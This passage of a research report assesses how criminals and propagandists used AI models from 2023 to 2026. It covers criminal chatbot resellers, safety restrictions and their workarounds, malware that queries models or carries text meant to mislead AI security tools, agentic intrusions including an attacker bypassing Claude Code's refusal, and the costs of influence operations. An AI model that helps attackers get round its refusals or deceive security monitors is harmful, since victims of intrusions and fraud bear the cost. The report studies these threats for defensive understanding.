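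Sellers of later products made bigger claims with little more to support them. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, by Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro, examined Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month and supposedly runs its own model on its own computers. The evidence suggested that it secretly passed customers' requests to mainstream models such as Google's. The researchers found no criminal group running a language model it had built itself, which makes sense given the cost of training one. They also found a site using the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they treated with suspicion. Rapid7 reports that current versions of WormGPT share no code with the original and are often just a layer on top of a commercial model.

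Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in the forum threads they studied, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. Forum members dismissed several as scams. Buyers had reason to be careful, because the seller of a criminal chatbot can read everything they type and take any data they have stolen.

Europol's prediction is hard to judge because Europol set no threshold for a key criminal business. Ciancaglini and Sancho think the market has settled around a few long-standing sellers, which is some evidence of steady demand. The NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. Such tools are on sale, but the NCSC also expected them to improve buyers' capabilities, and a product that does what ChatGPT does at a higher price is poor evidence of that.

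### What safety restrictions did to beginners

Schneier and Raghavan thought AI companies' safety rules would do little to stop scammers. The forums suggest that the rules may still slow many people down, even though they can be broken. From late 2024, users complained that workarounds for the main chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many turned to models they could run on their own computers, but these models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware.

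Hughes and colleagues concluded that the restrictions had added enough trouble and cost to hold back large-scale use by beginners, a finding they had not expected in a paper critical of AI hype. A criminal business needs a tool that works reliably, and beginners are less able than experts to fix one that stops working. The University of Edinburgh's press release about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes a little further and says the restrictions significantly reduced harm. The forum posts are better evidence that the restrictions added trouble and cost than that they reduced harm, because nobody has measured how many crimes they prevented. People with a reliable workaround also have good reason not to post about it.

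Fake sexual images of real people offer a useful comparison with cybercrime. In 2023, a forum seller charged $1 per picture, which implies that many customers could not easily make their own. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well restrictions work. In early 2026, the image generator in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, let users with no special skill create sexualised images of real people, prompting an outcry that included calls to ban X. How easy this abuse was depended heavily on what one company allowed its product to do.

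Restrictions do much less to stop criminals from using chatbots for ordinary programming. Most of the coding help that forum users described was generic, such as a script to sort emails, and a chatbot has no reason to refuse it.

### Has the barrier to entry collapsed?

Security companies describe the same period in much stronger terms. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that criminal AI moved from experimentation to "industrialization" by the end of 2025 and that the barrier to entry "has collapsed". Rapid7 writes that AI lets a wider range of people do tasks that used to take more time, skill or outside help.

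Their more detailed findings are closer to the academics' than these statements suggest. Ciancaglini and Sancho expect criminal AI to improve in 2026 but not surge, and warn against assuming that everyday criminals can do what state-backed hackers do. Rapid7 calls the market volatile, uneven and heavily exposed to hype, and says that, contrary to expectations, attackers have not embraced fully autonomous hacking. The companies and the academics agree that criminals rely on mainstream models, that most dark AI is repackaged, and that AI saves time on routine work.

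The main disagreement is about beginners. Ciancaglini and Sancho's best evidence that crime has become easier to enter comes from deepfake services, some of which are now free and need no technical knowledge. These services do lower the barrier, but mainly through software that makes images and voices. For text and code, the companies mostly show that cheap tools exist. Rapid7, for example, argues that the free chatbot KawaiiGPT makes crime seem accessible to novices, but finds little evidence that it does more than generate basic text. Rapid7 does not report how many novices used KawaiiGPT or what crimes they then committed.

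Up to the end of 2025, the forum evidence is stronger on this question because it includes beginners describing what they tried and where they got stuck. But security companies investigate real attacks, including those by people who never post on a forum, so they would be more likely than forum researchers to find out about a beginner who quietly succeeded with AI.

### Unskilled offenders who reportedly succeeded

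In early 2026, investigators found that a Russian-speaking attacker had compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, in more than 55 countries within about a month. According to The Record, Amazon's security researchers judged the attacker to be low-to-medium-skilled. The attacker used several commercial AI services to plan attacks, automate scripts and manage the operation, and got in through weak security settings rather than advanced technical flaws. A person of modest skill could probably have broken into some of these devices without AI. But AI seems to have let the attacker work at a larger scale, since Amazon's researchers associated a campaign of this size with larger and more sophisticated groups.

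Another case comes closer to the original prediction. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes an amateur who used AI agents to compromise more than a dozen companies. If the amateur could not have done this without the agents, the case fits the UK government's prediction.

The evidence is less clear for a 15-year-old in Japan, the subject of IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). The teenager allegedly used ChatGPT to develop software that disrupted the anime service Bandai Channel and deleted those accounts, and faces charges of business obstruction. But the defendant may not have been a beginner, since some teenagers program very well, and hobbyists were already breaking into company networks in the 1980s. A court would need to establish what the defendant could already do to determine how much ChatGPT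 contributed.

In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50. The hacker's skill is unclear, so the case is better evidence that attacks have become cheap than that beginners can carry them out.

Three of the four cases involved agents or extensive automation, which may explain why they differ so much from the forum posts of 2023 to 2025. Someone using a chatbot has to run the code, understand the error and ask the right question about it, which is where beginners said they got stuck. An agent can run the code, read the error and try again by itself. Beginners' complaints in 2026 show that this often fails, but an attacker who tries hundreds of poorly protected targets needs only some attempts to work.

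These four cases came after 2025, when the period covered by the UK government's prediction ended, so they cannot show that it came true on time. Taken literally, the prediction required only a few beginners to succeed, and the forum studies cannot rule out that some did. If it is read as a warning about a wave of newly capable criminals, it was wrong about 2025. The NCSC was more accurate when it wrote that any limited help with malicious software would highly likely go to people who were already capable, which is largely what forum users reported. In a later assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more groups, including non-state ones, the ability to break into computer systems. The 2026 cases fit that forecast much better than anything on the forums fit the government's prediction.

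## When did AI start to write malware and carry out intrusions?

Language models have been able to write pieces of malware (malicious software) since ChatGPT came out, but the first known malware to query a model during a real attack dates from 2025. That year, Anthropic also reported intrusions, or break-ins to computer systems, in which an AI agent carried out much of the attack. British and American agencies then reported a wave of attacks by people using AI agents in autumn 2026. The British forecasts of 2023 and early 2024 predicted few advanced uses of AI by 2025. They were mostly right, but the situation changed quickly afterwards.

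### Research, translation and scripts in 2023 and 2024

Soon after ChatGPT's release, researchers at the security company Check Point got it to write malicious code, though this wasn't evidence that criminals were doing so. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that state-backed hackers mainly used language models for research, translation and writing short programs to automate tasks, all of which many office workers were also doing with ChatGPT.

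Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) similarly describes hackers' typical use of AI in 2024 as technical support.

### Malware that consults a language model

Malware normally carries its instructions with it, so security software can recognise them. In June 2025, Google found malware that sent requests to a language model while running and acted on the answers. By November, Google had listed five malware families from that year with some connection to AI.

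| Malware | Role of AI | Google's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security software | In real use |
| PROMPTFLUX | Has a model rewrite its code to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Has a model write parts of a ransomware attack as it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Has a model write the commands for collecting documents | In real use |
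| QUIETVAULT | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to look for secrets | In real use |

Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse", but PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT were the only malware it described that queried a language model and had been used in real attacks. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, could not yet break into a computer or network, and its developer had disabled part of the code for rewriting itself.

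The Russian state hacking group APT28 used malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. An openly available Chinese model, reached through a public hosting service, wrote the malware's commands. CSIS, which calls the malware LAMEHUG, cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that it was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than other malware. That is plausible, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance. Relying on an outside service also gives defenders something to shut down, as Google did with the accounts and other resources behind PROMPTFLUX.

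Iranian state hackers inadvertently helped Google disrupt their campaign when they asked Gemini, Google's language model, for help with a script that contained the address of their control server and an encryption key. Gemini was more useful to other hackers, including one with suspected links to China who got help attacking cloud services and other unfamiliar systems. Such help may let a skilled hacker attack a wider range of targets without inventing any new technique.

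### Agents in real break-ins

In 2025, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which AI carried out steps of the attack as well as giving advice. In August, it reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign to steal data and extort money from the victims. In November, it disclosed a spying campaign in which an AI agent reportedly did most of the tasks, from researching the targets to copying their data. CSIS thinks a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible for the spying.

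Like other company reports, these accounts rest on records that outsiders cannot inspect. Counting tasks can also exaggerate how independent an agent was, because the agent might send thousands of routine requests while a person makes the few decisions that matter, such as which organisation to attack and when to stop. CSIS calls the spying campaign "a genuinely significant development" but notes that it was among the first confirmed cases of its kind. CSIS still described autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" in its analysis, which was written after Anthropic announced a powerful new model in April 2026.

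CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. One capable person used Claude Code and ChatGPT to research hundreds of servers and quickly improve the code for attacking them. Claude Code refused to help at first, but the attacker got around the refusal and was carrying out a live attack within 40 minutes. The attacker directed every stage, but CSIS believes they achieved far more than would have been possible without AI, which makes this one of the stronger cases for uplift.

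The attacker in Mexico also fits CrowdStrike's expectation that AI will most help moderately resourced groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira and North Korean hackers. These groups know enough to spot a model's mistakes but used to lack the staff to work quickly on many targets. In January 2024, the NCSC had instead expected the least skilled attackers to gain most, at least in phishing, and organised criminals to gain only minimally in malware.

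CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. Most of these attacks used existing methods. The figure could rise without any increase in hacking, because all of a busy gang's attacks may be counted once it starts using AI.

### An exploit for an unknown flaw

In February 2026, Google was still describing modest benefits to hackers from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that hackers had used AI in the last quarter of 2025 to become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

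Three months later, the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a more advanced use of AI. Well-known criminal groups had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet, and planned to use it against many targets at once. Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, the first such case it had identified. It alerted the maker of the affected software and may have stopped the attack before it began.

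Google's evidence included the style of the code, which had textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google's better argument is that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of mistake that language models are good at noticing and conventional testing tools tend to miss. The exploit was less powerful than "zero-day" may suggest, because it bypassed only the extra login check that follows a password, and the criminals still needed a valid username and password.

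Google described several other developments in May:

- Hackers with suspected links to China used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company.
- A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them.
- An Android program called PROMPTSPY sent Gemini a description of the phone's screen and followed its instructions about where to tap.
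- Hackers linked to Russia attacked Ukrainian organisations with malware that contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code as camouflage. One program checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places.

Google called this "industrial-scale" use of AI, but it also found that attackers most often used language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Its examples show that several groups were trying advanced methods, but they don't show how many attacks succeeded because of those methods.

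AI could do more in laboratory tests than it was doing in real attacks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 and reported that it had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. In testing, it produced working exploits in 72.4% of attempts. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected companies. CSIS argued that a significant gap remained between what AI could do in a laboratory and what attackers were using.

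### The rise in autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defence within months.

Many of the attacks that followed used agentic frameworks, which turn a language model into an agent equipped with hacking software. Security specialists use these frameworks to test systems with the owner's permission. One of them, ARTEX, came out in July 2026 with its code open to anyone, and the FBI says it has been used maliciously since at least August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

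On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic frameworks, and that ARTEX was getting the most attention. Attackers reportedly used ARTEX to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

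The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with tools already available to a typical attacker. The frameworks helped because they worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. They could find an exposed password or unprotected connection in minutes, when it might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In the harm formula, the agents mainly increased the number of attempts, though their thoroughness may also have raised the success rate. But they were noisy and easy to detect, and the NCSC thought ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

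The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes a broader shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". It says the campaigns have been under way since at least October and that their targets include government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the bureau uses the term because of an executive order by the Trump administration.

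Neither agency has published the numbers needed to measure the increase. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that involved automated AI tools, without giving a number.

The best British figures stop just before the rise. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, gives 1,831 reports of cyberattacks between September 2025 and August 2026. Of these, 337 needed the NCSC's support and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. Next year's review will be the first to cover the autumn attacks.

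Some of the rise may also come from AI attacks becoming easier to recognise. The FBI can sometimes identify ARTEX because its name appears in the network traffic or in files it leaves behind. A hacker who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it by hand leaves no such trace. Attackers can disguise tools like ARTEX, though, and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

A scan of internet data from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, according to ThreatRoundup, which took the number from The Hacker News. Nine in ten first appeared after 8 October, when ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, which had hosted its code, so removing the code did not stop people from using it. The count shows how quickly ARTEX spread, but not how much harm it did. It also isn't a count of attackers, because some of the panels belonged to researchers and security testers.

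### Why attacks rose when they did

Better models, agentic frameworks and cheap access all seem to have contributed. The timing best fits the frameworks, because the rise began within weeks of the first known misuse of ARTEX. But Google had seen hackers use similar tools by May and did not report a comparable wave of attacks. A framework's performance also depends on the model that makes its decisions, and the models were improving.

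Attackers did not need the best models. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Google found a professional trade in unauthorized access to commercial models, with services that hide the customer's identity and automatically open new accounts, sometimes to exploit free trials. This makes banning an account less effective, because the attacker can quickly get another.

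Nobody has measured how much the models and the frameworks each contributed. Researchers could test models from different years on the same network, first with a new framework and then with a simpler one. If the older models did nearly as well as the newer ones in the new framework, the framework would account for most of the improvement.

The most capable models are still improving. On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK AI Security Institute. The exercise had no planted flaw, so the models had to find a real one. This result came too late to explain the attacks since September, but attackers could gain similar abilities as cheaper models catch up.

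Defenders are using AI as well. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a British government pilot that found hundreds of possible security problems in government systems, some of them critical. Software makers were also fixing many more flaws. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

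That observation seems to conflict with the NCSC's report three weeks later of a marked rise since September. One possible explanation is that AI was finding many new flaws while attackers used agents mostly on old ones. A fix also protects only the organisations that install it. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they control their own systems. But David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers will probably benefit more in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

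### How the British forecasts held up

In October 2023, the UK government correctly judged that by 2025 criminals would be less likely to create novel malware with generative AI than to use it for scams and other familiar crimes. The clearest case of new AI-enabled malware in real use in 2025, PROMPTSTEAL, came from a state. The ransomware gang FunkSec said that AI had helped write its code, but CSIS reports that its ransomware shared encryption flaws with another ransomware family because both drew on faulty templates from WormGPT. CSIS also mentions VoidLink, a sophisticated malware framework written mostly with AI, but treats it as an outlier that shows what capable developers can do.

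Criminals also had limited need for new malware. According to a figure cited by CSIS, 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password can often use software already on the victim's computers. Forecasts about malware therefore covered only a small part of what AI might do for an intruder.

The UK government also thought AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, and no public evidence shows that it did. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, AI did most of the tasks but not all of them. In the attacks of autumn 2026, people still chose the targets and supervised the agents, according to ThreatRoundup. But if full automation means that AI does everything except choose the target, the automated attacks that the FBI describes, which run from researching a target to stealing its data, come much closer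 to it.

The NCSC predicted in January 2024 that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025 and highly likely to be restricted to attackers with expertise, resources and good training data. The timing was right, since hackers in 2024 mostly used AI for technical support. The prediction about skill also held up fairly well through 2025, as state hackers and a capable individual were behind the most advanced known cases.

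**The NCSC was wrong about why skill would matter.** It expected attackers to need large collections of malware or other data to train AI for sophisticated attacks. But APT28 used a public model, and the attacker in Mexico used ordinary commercial products. Specialised data can still help, but an attacker can give it to an existing model without training a new one. Google saw hackers experiment with an add-on for Claude based on more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities. The NCSC did see a realistic possibility that expertise, money and data would become less important as better models spread.

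It is harder to judge the NCSC's near-certain prediction that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks by January 2026. CrowdStrike's 89% increase falls within that period but does not isolate the effect of AI, and the much clearer warnings of autumn 2026 came after the deadline. The prediction only required AI to have some effect by then, which the attacks in Mexico make plausible.

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, predicted the events of 2026 better. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models, adapt AI-enabled security testing tools and offer the results as a service. Attackers did adapt a security testing tool, ARTEX, although they could get it free. The NCSC also predicted more attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates.

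The same assessment predicted that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. That forecast has held so far, partly because the autumn attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and would hardly count as advanced. But the assessment also associated using AI to find zero-days with skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own. If Google is right about the criminals' exploit, people outside government could use AI to find zero-days within a year, though nothing suggests that they were beginners.

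In November 2026, the NCSC made a new forecast that it is highly likely attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A single such attack would make the forecast correct, even if ordinary ransomware would have done the same damage.

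## Did propagandists adopt language models, and did it help them?

Propagandists in many countries now use language models, mostly to write more and to save time on office work. Most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed still reached few people. The one that got furthest relied heavily on human staff who did not know who they were working for.

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues listed seven ways in which language models might change influence operations.

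| Predicted change | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| More, and more varied, propagandists | Unproven |
| A bigger role for hired firms | Firms are common, but AI may not be the reason |
| Larger campaigns | Correct for output, but not shown for audiences |
| Cheaper and more efficient methods | Correct |
| New tactics, such as one-to-one chatbots | New tactics appeared, but chatbots played little part |
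| More credible and persuasive messages | More fluent, but not shown to be more persuasive |
| Campaigns that are harder to find | Mostly wrong for users of commercial models, unknown for others |

### How far the campaigns reached

Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published its first takedown report on influence operations in May 2024. The report covered two operations from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), the operations mainly used AI to write text such as social media posts and comments.

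OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The rating depends on where a message has spread, not on how many people believed it.

| Category | How far the campaign spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the campaign's own activity |
| 2 | Several platforms with little sign that real people shared the content, or one platform with some spread |
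| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify the message |
| 6 | The campaign leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2. Some of those in the 2026 reports scored higher.

| OpenAI report | Apparent origin | Main uses of AI | Category |
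|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | Posts and comments | 2 at most |
| February 2026 | Russia (two), China, and one network spread over several countries | Articles, comments, status reports | Low end of 4 for two of the four |
| June 2026 | China (two) | Comments, images, work reports | 1 |
| August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low end of 3 |
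| October 2026 | Russia, Iran | Internal reports (Russia), articles (Iran) | 5 (Russia), 4 (Iran) |

The Russian operation of October 2026 was the first in Category 5 that OpenAI had disrupted. OpenAI called it Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", the fake head of a supposed Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign that mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation but also interfered in Argentine and Bolivian politics. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to reveal that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

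ChatGPT's writing explains little of this success. The Russians mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with it. They did use it for fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

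Some claims about the campaign's success come from its operators, who had reason to impress their boss. The Bolivian denial and several fact-checks by news organisations are better evidence because they came from outside the operation.

The Iranian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls Bogus Bylines, invented at least seven journalists. It placed almost 100 articles under their names in about a dozen small and medium-sized news outlets. Johnson notes that the articles often got few comments or social media reactions.

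Two campaigns in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reached Category 4 by getting articles onto news sites. One defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian arrested in Argentina as an alleged cult leader. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers and fewer than ten reactions per post, but regional news sites in Argentina published some of its articles. The other placed articles praising Russia on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who does not seem to exist.

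A high rating therefore doesn't require a large audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute only at the low end of Category 3, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Ratings can also rest on weak signs of influence. OpenAI first put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and OpenAI (2025) found no post with more than four retweets.

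The higher ratings of 2026 may partly reflect which operations the companies found and chose to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says its cases are the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse. AI companies also see an operation's prompts, while social networks see its posts and the accounts behind them. For example, OpenAI started investigating the Godsin articles because of a tip from Meta, which banned the Facebook pages involved.

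### More propagandists, or the same ones with new tools?

Anthropic's report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes nine influence operations. They came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, according to the radio station WDBO. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines.

This list is more varied than OpenAI's first five cases, but many of these places had active propagandists before ChatGPT. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used data that Twitter released on fake accounts up to December 2021 to estimate that groups linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and groups linked to Turkey 15 million. Groups linked to Egypt, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates had also posted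 millions each. The list of countries may have grown because more companies are looking.

To confirm the prediction, we would need to find a group that began running campaigns because language models had made them affordable. The Rudnev campaign comes closest, since it was about one man's court case rather than a government's foreign policy. But it involved a for-hire operator in Pakistan, who was instructed to have each fake account post 20 times a day. The organisers could apparently afford human labour, so they might have run the campaign without ChatGPT.

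Hired firms appear in several other cases. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes one campaign to a team that probably worked at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team posed as Americans and complained that data centers were raising their electricity bills. OpenAI also thought the Iranian articles looked like the work of a commercial firm.

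Political actors were already turning to such firms before ChatGPT, as Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged. Confirming the prediction that automation would give these firms an advantage would require evidence that they won work from competitors or from governments' own propaganda departments. Some very large operations have stayed inside government. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad, which OpenAI thinks involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

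### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best measurement of how AI changes output comes from DCWeekly, a website that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. The study examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the change.

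Wack and colleagues then ran a survey experiment to compare how people reacted to articles from the two periods. The newer articles were as persuasive as the older ones, and *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that they also seemed no less credible.

This is good evidence that a real propaganda site produced more without its articles getting worse. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the whole increase, because the site could have gained money or staff at the same time. Doubling the number of articles also doesn't necessarily double the number of readers. Producing more articles that are as persuasive as before would help a propagandist, but Goldstein and colleagues had suggested that messages might become more persuasive.

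CopyCop, another Russian operation, has also grown. It launched more than 200 websites in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Register* (2025). The security company Recorded Future (2025) found that CopyCop was probably writing articles with two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 model on its own computers. But its methods were broadly the same as before, with only marginal improvements aimed at its reach, resilience and credibility.

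### Office work

The most accurate prediction has been that AI would make existing methods more efficient, though much of the gain seems to be in routine administration. Operators of the data center campaign used ChatGPT to edit their work reports, extract usernames from text and write code to log in to several social networks automatically. The Chinese law enforcement user also had ChatGPT edit status reports. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes how Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

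The data center operators also planned to test different topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, the kind of testing that Goldstein and colleagues had expected to become cheaper. But most of the operators' posts that OpenAI identified got little or no response.

Recorded Future judges in *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI has almost certainly improved Iran's influence operations without fundamentally changing their strategy.

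### How much money a model saves

Musser's 2023 cost model estimates when a propagandist saves money by having a person check a language model's drafts instead of writing every post. The two costs per post are

written by a person = w / L

written by a model and checked by a person = (w / (αL) + c) / p

Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. A person can generate and check drafts α times as fast as they can write posts, each draft costs c in computing, and a share p of the drafts are good enough to use. Dividing by p accounts for the time and computing that go into unused drafts.

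Press reports about Russian troll farms, offices where people write posts for fake accounts, suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. From these ranges, Musser estimated an average cost of $0.44 per human-written post. Computing cost about a cent per draft, so labour accounts for most of the cost with or without a model. If computing were free, the model would save money whenever the share of usable drafts was greater than 1/α, where α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post.

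If a person earning $4.40 an hour can write 10 posts or check 50 drafts in that time, each draft costs 8.8 cents in labour and 1 cent in computing.

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable post | Compared with $0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.98 | 123% more |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% less |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% less |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% less |

Musser did not know how fast people could check drafts, so he tried values of α from 2 to 10, along with the ranges for wages and output. On average, a model started to save money when about 25% of its drafts were usable. At 75%, it cut the cost of writing by more than two-thirds and saved over $3 million on a campaign of 10 million tweets. Propagandists now generate comments in batches and post them word for word, so presumably more than 25% of their drafts are usable.

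### Was writing ever the main cost?

Musser's figures cover only the cost of producing text. He notes that maintaining many fake accounts often costs more. If writing makes up a quarter of a campaign's budget, cutting the cost of writing by 70% reduces the whole budget by only 17.5%.

The Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll farm, had an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014, and probably spent about half of it on wages for its 600 staff. If all of them had been writers, a 70% saving on wages would have cut the budget by about 35%. That might be decisive for a private group, but a few million dollars is a small sum for a government.

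Propagandists find it harder to reach an audience than to produce text. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped them write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was getting content in front of people in a credible way. OpenAI's February 2026 report supports this by comparing posts that ChatGPT wrote in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts posting them was probably a main reason.

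Some propagandists seem to take over existing accounts instead of building an audience. The X account of an outlet called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers, but it dated from 2014, had originally used another name, and had gone years without posting. OpenAI considered this history typical of a compromised account. It put the operation at the low end of Category 2.

Copying can also take less work than using AI. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the International Burke Institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. The operation used ChatGPT only to write posts and comments promoting the site. To look credible, the institute also listed well-known academics as its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the list included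 at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

All this supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that distributing propaganda was harder than writing it. But AI may soon help with distribution too. Code that logs in to many accounts and manages their conversations reduces the cost of distribution, a cost Musser left out of his calculation.

Musser was also right to doubt that monitoring by AI companies would deter propagandists who had an alternative. He calculated that if a freely available model was 90% as good as a commercial one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million tweets. CopyCop apparently runs its own copies of Llama, and the Chinese "cyber special operations" use Chinese models on local computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister,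 the operators apparently went ahead without it.

### Writing for chatbots

Goldstein and colleagues expected propagandists to use chatbots to persuade people one to one. OpenAI's main influence cases do not include such chatbots, but fraudsters already use something similar. A scam network that OpenAI traced to Cambodia used a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist to greet Indonesian men, before workers using ChatGPT took over the conversation. Fraudsters may have adopted chatbots first because a scammer can earn thousands of dollars from one conversation, while most propagandists gain little from changing one person's mind.

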